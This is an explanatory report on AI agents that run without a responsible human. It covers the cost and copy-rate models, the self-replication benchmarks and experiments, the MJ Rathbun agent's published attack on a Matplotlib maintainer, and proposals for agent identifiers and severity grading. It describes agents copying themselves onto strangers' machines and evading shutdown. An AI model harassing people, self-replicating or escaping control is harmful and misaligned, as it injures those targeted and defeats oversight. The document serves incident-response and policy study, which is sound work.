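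The swindler's case is the most awkward result, because "ownerless" is a strange word for an agent he controls. For the victims, though, his agent is much like the abandoned one. An incident log should still note that somebody appears to be directing the agent, since finding him might end the problem. If investigators haven't looked at the records yet, the right entry is "unknown".

The wording also distinguishes between two ways the translator might have disappeared. If she died, her agent has been ownerless since that day, even if nobody notices for a year. If she moved abroad and lost interest, the answer depends on whether a letter from the host would reach her and whether her password still works. If she remembers the agent and could shut it down that afternoon, she is still its responsible human, though a negligent one. The 14 days begin once she has forgotten about it or can no longer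 be reached.

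## Estimating how long an agent could run with nobody behind it

The 14-day limit in that definition matters only for agents that can run for more than two weeks without help. How long an agent lasts depends mainly on its money, its host and its ability to move elsewhere. Qu and colleagues discuss all three in their account of self-sovereign agents, and give formulas for the money and for the copies.

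### Four properties and four levels

A self-sovereign agent, on their definition, has four properties:

1. Operational independence: it works without anyone overseeing it in real time.
2. Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
3. Persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
4. Adaptive capability: it changes its methods or tools when conditions change.

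Qu and colleagues expect agents to acquire these properties in stages.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computers that a sponsor provides | Anyone who ends the program or revokes its passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, pay its own bills and earn at least what it costs to run | The host, by shutting down its server |
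| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies elsewhere that take over its keys and memory | People who remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise, test and replace its own methods and code | No single party |

The translator's agent pays its bills from its own earnings but lives on one server, so it is at Level 2 whenever it earns enough to cover them. A low level doesn't guarantee that anyone is responsible for an agent. The agent whose engineer left the company without telling anyone about it may be at Level 1, but it could run for years with its server charged to a company card every month. Qu and colleagues call stopping a Level 1 agent trivial, which is true only if somebody knows the agent exists.

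### When the money runs out

An agent reaches Level 2 when it breaks even:

> E[R] ≥ C_op, where C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

All amounts cover the same period, such as a day. Suppose business is slow when the translator disappears, and her agent has the following invented daily figures.

| Symbol | Meaning | Amount per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E[R] | Expected revenue, the agent's average income | $20 |
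| C_inf | Running the model | $16 |
| C_tool | Outside services, such as paid searches | $5 |
| C_cloud | Server and storage | $4 |
| C_tx | Transaction fees | $1 |
| C_retry | Failed attempts and repeats | $2 |
| C_op | Total operating cost | $28 |

The agent loses $8 a day. If it has $400 in reserve, it can run for 50 days:

> Days of operation = reserves ÷ (C_op − E[R]) = 400 ÷ (28 − 20) = 50

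The agent never breaks even, but it still runs for seven weeks without a responsible human. An agent must break even to run indefinitely, but it can do a lot of damage in much less time.

The estimate depends heavily on income. With no income, the agent would last 14 days. With $24 a day it would last 100 days, and with $28 a day the money would never run out. Income will probably fall after the owner leaves, since nobody answers complaints or looks for new customers, so the estimate of 50 days is more likely to be too high than too low.

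Billing dates can matter just as much. In this example the host receives $20 of the daily $28, or $600 for a 30-day month. If the translator disappears just after the agent has paid a month in advance, the agent can afford one more bill and runs for 60 days. If she disappears the day before a bill is due, $400 won't cover it, and the agent stops when the host cuts off service for nonpayment.

The invented total is at least plausible. Qu and colleagues mention that one open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day. But an estimate based on the model's price alone may leave out most of a real agent's costs. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) estimates what agents cost at public cloud prices and finds that when an agent relies heavily on tools, most of the cost comes from things other than the model. For example,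 an agent's rented work environment continues to incur charges while the agent waits for the model to respond.

An agent can also stop while it still has money, for example because a payment card expires or because a service changes its login page and the agent can't work out the new one. Adaptive capability is meant to deal with such problems, but Qu and colleagues consider it unreliable so far, because agents that revise their own methods often get worse at things they could already do.

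### Copies started and removed

An agent that can copy itself may outlive any one server. Qu and colleagues say that persistence becomes practical when

> λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are ten copies, each starts 0.3 new copies a week on average, and hosts remove copies at a rate of 0.2 per copy per week. The population grows by about 10% a week and reaches about 27 after ten weeks. If the two rates are reversed, the population shrinks, but it takes about 23 weeks to fall from ten copies to one, so an agent that fails this condition won't necessarily stop quickly either.

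A small population can die out by chance even if it meets the condition. If copies start and disappear independently, the chance that a single copy's line eventually ends is λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn, or two in three with the favorable rates above. The chance that the lines of ten copies all end is (2/3)^10, which is less than 2%. Removing an agent's only copy therefore does far more to stop it than removing one copy out of ten.

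Copies also cost money, so an agent that covers its costs from its own income can multiply only as fast as it finds new work. If the translator's agent started a second copy that served the same customers, income would stay at $20 a day while costs doubled to $56. The reserves would then last 11 days instead of 50.

The estimate also depends on who controls the money. If all the copies share a wallet with the person who launched them, that person can hinder them by emptying it, but nobody can do this if each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the creator to appear first, because payment gives people a reason to build such agents. If they are right, many early self-funding agents will have somebody behind them collecting the profits.

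### What public weights change

*Personality self-replicators*, an essay from March 2026, lists four ways to shut down an agent that has spread out of its owner's control: hosts can close its servers, model providers can refuse to serve it, payment services can cut off its funds, and someone can find a security flaw in its software. Public weights eliminate only the option of refusing to serve the model. An agent running on downloaded weights still needs a computer, and usually accounts and a way to pay, all of which other people can withdraw.

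The essay is mainly about agents that copy only their instructions and memory. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, while a large model's weights can take up a terabyte.

| | Copies only its instructions and memory | Also carries its model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 50 kilobytes | About 1 terabyte for 500 billion parameters |
| Time to upload at 10 megabits per second | Less than a second | About nine days |
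| What the new machine needs | An ordinary small server | Enough memory and processing power to run the model |
| Who can stop the copy | The host, the model provider or a payment service | The host or a payment service |

Smaller models are much faster to move. One with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at the same precision, so uploading it takes 12 hours on that connection or seven minutes on one a hundred times faster. If the weights are public, the agent doesn't need to upload them. It can send its 50 kilobytes of files to a new machine and download the model there, which lets it move quickly and still not depend on a model provider.

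The size of the best models offers some protection. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, thinks a current large model spreading covertly would be easy to detect because storing and running it takes so much computing power, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. He also points out that a copied weight file is identical to the original, so a model that spreads this way does not evolve. However, agents rewrite their instruction files, and copies inherit the changes. If market pressure pushes a population of ownerless agents toward crime, as some researchers fear, it will probably do so by changing these files rather than the weights.

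### Tests of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an early set of tests, *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), in April 2025. *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money or computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. That is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts meets it.

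Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use. AISI's *RepliBench* summary explains that such failures are more informative than successes, because a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate, while one that can do each part may still fail to combine them. The tests also used simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible, which may be easier to deal with than real ones.

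Scores rose quickly after that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still weak at setting up copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, gave eight models five tasks each, and they completed 26 of the 40 combinations.

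Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the whole process in one run, using open-weight models (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They told an agent to break into another server and set up a working copy of its model and software there. A run counted as a success if the copy responded to requests.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
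| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open) | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 36 | 29 | 81% |

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own systems, so Claude couldn't copy them and installed a Qwen model instead. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and its success rate falls to 7% if refusals count as failures. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model because an operator can remove them cheaply.

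In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened. Each copy had everything it needed to run and would have kept going if the researchers had not ended the experiment.

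These results show that open-weight models can replicate under favorable conditions, but they don't provide a realistic value for λ_spawn. The target servers each had one easy weakness and no other defenses, and they already had the expensive processors that the model needed. Success rates also fell along the chain in the larger set of trials, to 9% for the second copy and 6% for the third. A copy that made one attempt a day and succeeded 6% of the time would start a new copy about every 17 days, so the copies would eventually die out if hosts removed each one within two weeks. A copy could try much more often than that, but each attempt could get it noticed.

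The newest study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices that nobody has to rent. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, a short 200-token email takes almost nine minutes.

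In a second experiment, Anthropic simulated a network of eight such devices and told an agent on one of them to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller models managed individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence. They did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones, even though their weights stayed the same. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

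Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objects that the experiment was "engineered to succeed", because the researchers used their own software to launch the agents, told them to spread and left the devices without passwords. His objection about the passwords is fair, and Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper bound for that reason. GLM-5.2 is also too large for a single TV box, so the test doesn't show an agent copying its own model from one cheap device to the next.

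If such an agent appeared, it would hardly need money, because the owners of the hijacked devices would pay for the electricity. The break-even condition would then be irrelevant, and how long the agent ran would depend only on how fast it copied itself and how fast people removed the copies. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double within days. If it doubled every three days, people would have to remove about a fifth of all copies every day to keep the number from growing.

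In both studies, people told the agents to spread. An abandoned agent usually has no such instruction, and the translator's agent has none. That makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure, but they don't say how often this would happen in ordinary work.

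### Whether agents can earn their keep

The evidence that agents can fund themselves is much weaker. The best-known examples come from cryptocurrency: Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and crypto wallet, and Spore.fun, the project whose agents bred successors, which also let those agents compete with one another. Qu and colleagues describe such systems as economically limited because most depend on a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins, and a change in a platform's rules could end it.

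People built and launched both projects, and meme coins earn money only while somebody buys them. Qu and colleagues don't report how much else people did, such as choosing which posts to publish, approving payments or fixing failures. Without that information, neither project's income is good evidence of how long it would have lasted alone, because an agent that needs a person to restart it every week will stop within a week of losing that person, however much it earns.

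Earnings from ordinary work would be better evidence. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is almost $29 a day, just enough to cover the hypothetical costs of the translator's agent. But the source is a LinkedIn post by the man who built the agent, and one good week doesn't establish a steady income. *Personality self-replicators* describes many other attempts that failed and some that succeeded, from prediction markets to job applications, but says most of them are hard to tell from hype.

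Systematic tests give mixed evidence on whether agents can cover their own costs. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Qu and colleagues concluded from two benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, that agents could earn enough to do so on a range of tasks. In the April version, they called the evidence limited and pointed out that a leading agent had completed only 2.5% of the index's freelance projects. Both statements can be true, because an agent that succeeds once in 40 attempts still spends only $200 to earn $300 if each attempt costs $5 and a finished job pays $300. However, real customers would stop hiring it long before the fortieth attempt.

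The 2.5% figure is from 2025 and is almost certainly out of date, because the latest Claude Opus improved sharply on its predecessor in Amazon's very long tasks. Open-weight models still do far worse than it on those tasks, which suggests that self-funding will be harder for them for a while. Doing better work also doesn't help an agent get around a platform's ban on automated accounts or its demand for proof of identity.

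An abandoned agent has a large advantage here over one that escapes or starts with nothing. The translator opened its accounts, passed the identity checks and found its customers before she left. Her agent doesn't have to fool a bank or build a reputation, because it can keep using her accounts and reputation until the money runs out or someone closes an account. For the next year or so, an agent that has inherited a working business, or a company card that nobody checks, seems more likely to run for a long time without an owner than one that has to earn its first dollar.

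## Finding out who is behind a running agent

From outside, an agent whose operator is hiding looks the same as an agent with no operator, and in either case a victim has no one to complain to. If the translator's customers received strange invoices, they couldn't tell whether she had died, was ignoring them or had turned to fraud. One company owned the agents throughout the July break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face didn't know whose they were when it announced the attack. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, current login and logging practices rest on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action online. That assumption fails with a persistent agent, and an investigator usually has to start without knowing who, if anyone, is operating it.

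### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who decide which changes go into it. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a hint that it ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

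The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to its own blog, where it had published an attack of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh by name. According to 404 Media, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and complained that he had rejected the code only because an AI had written it. Shambaugh writes in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent later posted an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. He publicly asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, but nobody did for several days.

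About six days after the attack, the operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched among models from several providers, so no provider saw everything it did. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, blog about the work and manage its own schedule. When it reported a comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, they told it to act more professionally. The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand, but didn't explain why they left the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the GitHub account became inactive.

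An incident log that tracked permission and responsibility separately would have changed as follows.

| Stage (2026) | What had just emerged | Whose permission was missing | Was there a responsible human? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 11 | The attack appears, and the account looks automated | Matplotlib's, because no human was involved in the code | Unknown |
| The next few days | Nobody answers the public request | Matplotlib's | Unknown, but "no" is likelier than before |
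| About February 17 | An anonymous operator describes the setup | Matplotlib's, and arguably the operator's | Probably |
| Soon afterward | The account goes quiet after Shambaugh's request | The same | Probably, though nobody has confirmed a name |

It is hard to tell whether the operator permitted the attack. They had let the agent choose how to respond, but one of its few rules, set in its instruction file, was not to be obnoxious, and the attack arguably broke that rule.

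The last column is uncertain for a different reason. The operator knew about the agent and apparently could stop it, which meets two of the four conditions for a responsible human. The other two, identity and answerability, depend on whether account records identify a real person. If they do, the agent had a responsible human even on the days when it seemed abandoned. Otherwise, it counts as ownerless under the sample definition, although somebody was sending it instructions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, lists the deployer as unknown.

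Shambaugh also estimated who was behind the attack. He gave 75% to the agent acting without direction, 20% to the operator having ordered or approved the post, and 5% to a human posing as an AI. The first explanation is supported by the agent having researched and written long posts faster than a person could, and by its apology, which doesn't fit a prank. But the operator was anonymous, could have sent messages at any time, and may have invented the whole account. These odds bear on whether the operator authorized the attack, but not on whether the agent was ownerless, because all three explanations involve a person.

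### The evidence, from easiest to hardest to get

Anyone can collect records of an agent's public behavior within hours. Following a reader's instructions, Shambaugh used GitHub's public records to show that MJ Rathbun had been active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was doing most of it. But the long hours don't show whether the agent had an owner, because a timer can keep an agent running at night either way. He also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone, but the pattern seemed to reflect when American users were online, since the agent was often replying to them. People can also fake automation. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on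 Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

Next, the investigator can send a notice asking whoever is in charge to reply, and wait a few days. But the agent itself may answer. The agent MJ Rathbun posted a comment saying that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, yet the same comment said it had deployed itself. Shambaugh therefore asked anyone claiming to be the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test keeps out pranksters, but an agent that controls its own accounts could pass it. A claim would be more convincing if the claimant stopped the program at an agreed time and the host confirmed that it had stopped.

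An owner's silence is also ambiguous. The owner may be on vacation, following a lawyer's advice to say nothing, or watching for entertainment. While Shambaugh waited for an answer, MJ Rathbun's operator was hearing about the complaints from the agent itself. Companies can at least make themselves easier to reach. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises those that train or test advanced agents to set up channels where affected outsiders can report an incident.

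Hosting and account records are much better evidence. They can show who opened an account, which card paid for it, and when and from where someone last logged in. But the host, the email provider and sites like GitHub hold these records, and outsiders usually need a court order to get them. Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that finding the operator would likely take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, another to Google, and perhaps more after that. Tracing takes more steps when an agent combines components from several companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues that liability law still assumes a single agent with one developer, one deployer and one user, and wants lawmakers to require traceability before courts have to improvise.

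The name on an account may also be out of date, as the translator's is, and logins can be misleading. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that many people give agents their passwords, which lets the agents impersonate them. If the translator did this, her mailbox would record a login in her name every half hour for as long as the agent ran, and an investigator might mistake her for an attentive owner. A login that required her phone or a physical security key would be much better evidence that she was still there.

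Banks, payment companies and hosts can trace money to and from an agent. Regular transfers from the agent's account to somebody's personal account suggest that a person is collecting the profits. Incoming money is weaker evidence that someone is behind the agent, because a company card can keep paying for a server that everyone has forgotten. An agent that covers all its costs from its own income may have no owner, or its owner may not want a card on file. Cryptocurrency makes tracing harder. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that it has no built-in identity layer, so an investigator may see every payment and still not know who made any of them.

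The agent's configuration and logs come last because they sit on its server, where only the operator and sometimes the host can read them. Messages a person typed on a given day show that someone was directing the agent that day, but the agent can usually edit its own files. MJ Rathbun's operator shared its personality file, which matched a copy the agent had published except for a few missing lines at the end. Some lines had spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them ("Your a scientific programming God!"). Others read like AI writing, and the operator didn't know when two of the most combative ones had appeared. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the public ones, so he couldn't check any of this.

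Identifying the model doesn't identify the operator. If a company serves the model, its customer account for the agent may lead to a person, although MJ Rathbun's operator made this harder by switching between providers. If the weights are public, there may be no account, and a popular model has so many users that knowing an agent runs on it barely narrows the search.

### Combining weak clues

None of the early clues proves much alone, but they can add up. Suppose an investigator finds a persistent agent with no obvious owner. To keep the example simple, assume that account records would eventually lead to any operator who exists, so "ownerless" means that nobody is there. All the figures are invented:

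- Before looking at any evidence, the investigator thinks 5% of such agents are ownerless.
- A notice goes unanswered for 90% of ownerless agents and 30% of owned ones. (An ownerless agent may still have a friend or relative of its former owner who replies.)
- Of the ownerless agents, 80% live entirely on their own income, compared with 10% of the owned ones.

It is easiest to follow the arithmetic by imagining 2,000 agents.

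| | Ownerless | Owned | Share that are ownerless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All agents | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Nobody answers the notice | 90 | 570 | 14% |
| Nobody answers, and the agent lives on its own income | 72 | 57 | 56% |

The same calculation in odds is shorter:

> (5 ÷ 95) × (90 ÷ 30) × (80 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.26, and 1.26 ÷ 2.26 ≈ 56%

An unanswered notice only modestly raises the estimated probability that an agent has no owner, because so many owners ignore notices. The funding clue raises it more because it is eight times as common among ownerless agents as among owned ones.

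Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether the agent has an owner. Owners who ignore notices must therefore be no more likely than other owners to let their agents run on money the agents earn. That is doubtful, because an operator who is hiding has a reason to do both. If 40% of the agents whose owners ignore notices were self-funded instead of 10%, the bottom row would have 228 owned agents instead of 57, and the estimate would be 24%.

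The starting figure matters just as much, and nobody has a good count of ownerless agents. The same two clues give about 20% if the starting figure is 1%, and about 86% if it is 20%. An investigator should therefore report the range and treat the 56% as a rough guide.

Direct evidence can outweigh both clues. Suppose the host finds that someone logged in last week with a physical security key, which happens with half of the silent, self-funded agents that have owners and only 2% of those that don't (perhaps a relative found the key). That leaves about 28 owned agents and one or two ownerless ones, so the estimated chance that the agent has no owner falls back to about 5%. Asking the host is usually worthwhile before relying heavily on silence.

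### Identifiers for agents

Investigators could more easily find out who is behind an agent if agents carried identification. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball proposes an identifier like a Social Security number, which an American child receives once and keeps for life. When an agent orders a product, everyone involved in the sale should be able to see that the agent belongs to a particular person. Agents with no human behind them would get their own identifiers. If one of these agents committed crimes, it could lose access to legitimate business and have its assets frozen, while law-abiding ones could continue trading.

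Ball leaves open whether an identifier should belong to a single agent or to a whole model family. If a family shared one identifier, crimes by some agents could get every self-sovereign agent on the same model blacklisted. He thinks this would give AI systems that do AI research an incentive to align their successors well. Shared identifiers seem a poor fit for open-weight models, though, because anyone can retrain a downloaded copy to misbehave, and honest agents running the original could then be blacklisted for it.

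Hadfield and colleagues describe a more private design, which came out of a workshop with 25 participants in August 2026. It works roughly like a license plate:

1. The agent registers with an independent registry and names its principal, the person or organization legally responsible for it.
2. The registry issues a pseudonymous identifier that doesn't reveal who the principal is.
3. A business dealing with the agent can ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for more, such as which model the agent uses or what it has permission to do.
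4. If the agent causes harm, a victim can ask the registry to trace it. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through due process of law.

The technical name is "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing login systems, a pairwise identifier is different for each service a user logs in to, so services can't use it to link their records. This protects privacy, but five victims of the same agent couldn't tell that it had cheated all of them unless the registry told them. Ball's permanent number would let them make that connection, but with less privacy. Hadfield and colleagues also want a system to record an agent's ancestry, because people can copy, split or merge agents, and some agents last only milliseconds.

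Much of the technology for identifying who is behind an agent already exists. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project that would adapt current standards to agents. One is OAuth, which lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. The user approves a specific kind of access, a server issues a digital token with those limits, and the calendar service checks the token on each request. Another, SPIFFE, gives each running program a cryptographic identity. With these standards, the translator's email provider could record that her agent logged in on her behalf, rather than that she logged in herself.

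Tokens can also expire, so the translator's email provider could enforce the same two-week check-in as a host, and her agent would lose access to its mailbox soon after she vanished. But if software renews the token automatically, the agent keeps its access and her name stays in the log after she is gone. A registry entry can go out of date in the same way.

NIST's project is at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the project's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST is still requesting comments on the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for "AI".) Booth and colleagues also limit the first phase to agents inside companies, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources, which an investigator most needs to identify. PYMNTS's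 *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity either.

A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would go further. It would create a list of agent software providers that people could use to establish human ownership, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The bill would also require NIST to find or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The list would do little to identify someone who assembles an agent from free software and downloaded weights, because no provider is involved.

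### Whether self-run agents would carry them

Nothing in a downloaded model can force it to show an identifier. The operator controls the software around it and can leave the identifier out, copy someone else's or have the agent pose as a human. Companies already dispute the use of much simpler labels, such as the header a program sends to identify itself to a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent had violated the rules for this header, according to the National Law Review.

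Pressure to carry an identifier therefore has to come from the services that agents need. A bank, payment company or cloud host can refuse an agent without one, and most agents that want to earn money will need at least one of these services. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for opening bank accounts or renting AI chips than for ordinary activity. They also warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance may turn to cryptocurrency, and suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has approved its use. This safeguard is weak for open-weight models because operators can remove the refusal with further training.

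The usefulness of identifiers depends on the type of case. The translator would probably have registered her agent if her payment company required it, so an investigator could quickly find her name and then discover that she was gone. An honest self-sovereign agent might register under Ball's scheme to keep its access to customers, but under the license-plate design it would have no principal to name. A swindler would use a stolen identifier or none. An investigator can infer little from a missing identifier at present, because almost no agents have one, but could infer more if most honest operators adopted them.

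Identifying agents would reduce people's anonymity mainly because some agents pretend to be people, so a website that wants to exclude unidentified agents has to check its human visitors too. Ball accepts that human users would need unique identifiers for his system to work, but he wants to preserve anonymous speech. For example, a social media site could learn that a human had opened an account without learning which human. He would not extend this anonymity to people who use large-scale cloud computing or order synthetic DNA. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that a central registry could expose sensitive information about agents and their principals.

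| Proposal | Who could learn the responsible person's name | What happens to an agent with no human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball's persistent identifier | The parties to a transaction | It gets its own identifier and can be blacklisted |
| Hadfield and colleagues' "license plate" | The registry, and others on request or through legal process | It can't register, because it has no principal |
| Schiavi's "human-of-record" | Everyone | It has no place in the scheme |

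The last row comes from Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist who responded to the Matplotlib case in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. He wants every agent to have a publicly named person who authorized what it may do, can always stop it and remains answerable for it. This is the simplest rule for victims, but it would also expose every operator to harassment, including people who run agents for legitimate but unpopular causes. Although Shambaugh had more reason than most to want a name, he kept the clues he found about the operator's location and demographic to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

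A registry that keeps names sealed until a court or another lawful authority requests them seems the better option. Identification would be required for bank accounts and large amounts of computing power but optional for posting online. This would not have protected Shambaugh from the attack, since publishing a blog post would not require identification. If the operator had registered the agent anyway, one request to the registry could have replaced the chain of subpoenas. Otherwise, Shambaugh would still have had to wait for someone to write to him, as he did in February.

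## Grading a case and deciding what to do

Hosts, payment companies and incident teams often have to act before anyone knows who is behind an agent. They need a record they can fill in with partial evidence and correct later, and a response they can undo if the record turns out to be wrong.

### Five findings

1. Permission: name each party whose permission is missing and the act that it didn't permit. "Nobody's" is a valid entry.
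2. Responsible human: write yes, no or unknown. If the answer is no, say which of the four conditions fails.
3. Stopping: say who could stop every copy of the agent, and how long that would take.
4. Reach: list the money, accounts, data and machines that the agent can get at, including any that its instructions never mention.
5. Certainty: next to each of the other entries, note how sure the assessor is and what evidence would change it.

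If the agent is already doing damage, the assessor should try to stop it first and fill in the record afterward. Each entry also needs a date. In the Matplotlib case, the second entry went from "unknown" to "probably" in less than a week, although the agent hadn't changed.

### A severity scale for agents that haven't hurt anyone

Once an agent has done damage, that damage is the best measure of how serious the case is. Before then, the findings on stopping and reach give a rough idea of how much damage the agent could do. The following scale is only an illustration.

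| Grade | How hard the agent is to stop | What it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It will stop by itself within days | Its own files and public web pages |
| 1 | One known party can stop it within a day | A few thousand dollars, or a few people's private data |
| 2 | Several parties have to act together, or someone keeps restarting it | Large sums, many people's private data, or strangers' computers |
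| 3 | Nobody knows how to stop all of it | Equipment or services that people's lives depend on |

The translator's agent gets a 1 for stopping, because her host can shut it down. For reach, a 3 is easy to justify if patients rely on its translations of medicine leaflets and no human checks them. Without the leaflets, its reach would probably be a 1 too.

Adding the two grades together would give a misleading total. An agent that nobody can stop but that can only read public web pages scores 3 + 0, and an agent that controls a hospital's drug pumps and will shut down on Friday scores 0 + 3. Both total 3, but people have months to find a solution for the first agent, while somebody should phone the hospital now about the second. Multiplying the grades is worse, since both agents then score zero.

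Multiplying the grade by its probability causes a similar problem. A 10% chance of a grade 3 becomes 0.3, which ranks below a certain grade 1, even though the possible grade 3 is more urgent to investigate. Adding one point for missing permission and one for a missing owner would give the July break-in and the abandoned translation agent the same score, even though there was a company to call about the break-in and there is only the host to call about the translation agent.

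To decide which of 200 open cases to look at first, an incident team can sort them by reach and then by stopping, while keeping all five entries visible. A law needs a single threshold, which could be the lack of a responsible human plus a grade of at least 2 for either reach or stopping. That would exclude most inbox-sorting agents that people have forgotten about.

### Four invented cases

A student sets up an agent that copies bird sightings from a public website to her own page. The agent runs a small open-weight model on a university server and has no money. She graduates and forgets about it. The university lets graduates keep their accounts for a year.

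A programmer launches an agent that subtitles videos. He announces that it now belongs to nobody and deletes his passwords. The agent runs on one rented server, earns $40 a day, spends $28 a day and holds $3,000 in cryptocurrency.

A third agent sends small businesses fake bills for renewing their web addresses. Somebody rewrites its instructions most weekdays, but the hosting account is in a stolen name. No business has paid so far.

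The last agent maintains an online archive of scientific papers. Its owner told it to keep the archive available whatever happened, and then she died. When the host announces it is closing, the agent copies itself to three rented servers and to two badly secured computers belonging to strangers.

| | Bird sightings | Subtitles | Fake bills | Archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose permission is missing | Nobody's | Nobody's | The host's, which it gave to a false name | The two strangers' |
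| Responsible human | No, she has forgotten it | No, he can't stop it | No, although somebody directs it | No |
| Stopping | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Reach | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Least certain finding | Whether the server opens onto anything else | Whether he really gave up control | Who is directing it | How many copies exist |

Reasonable assessors would disagree about every column. The bird agent's task is harmless, but its server may be on the university's network, where a stranger who took over the agent could try to break into other machines. An assessor who grades what the agent does would give it a 0 for reach, while one who grades what it could access might give it a 2. The second approach is safer, but it takes longer because someone has to check the network.

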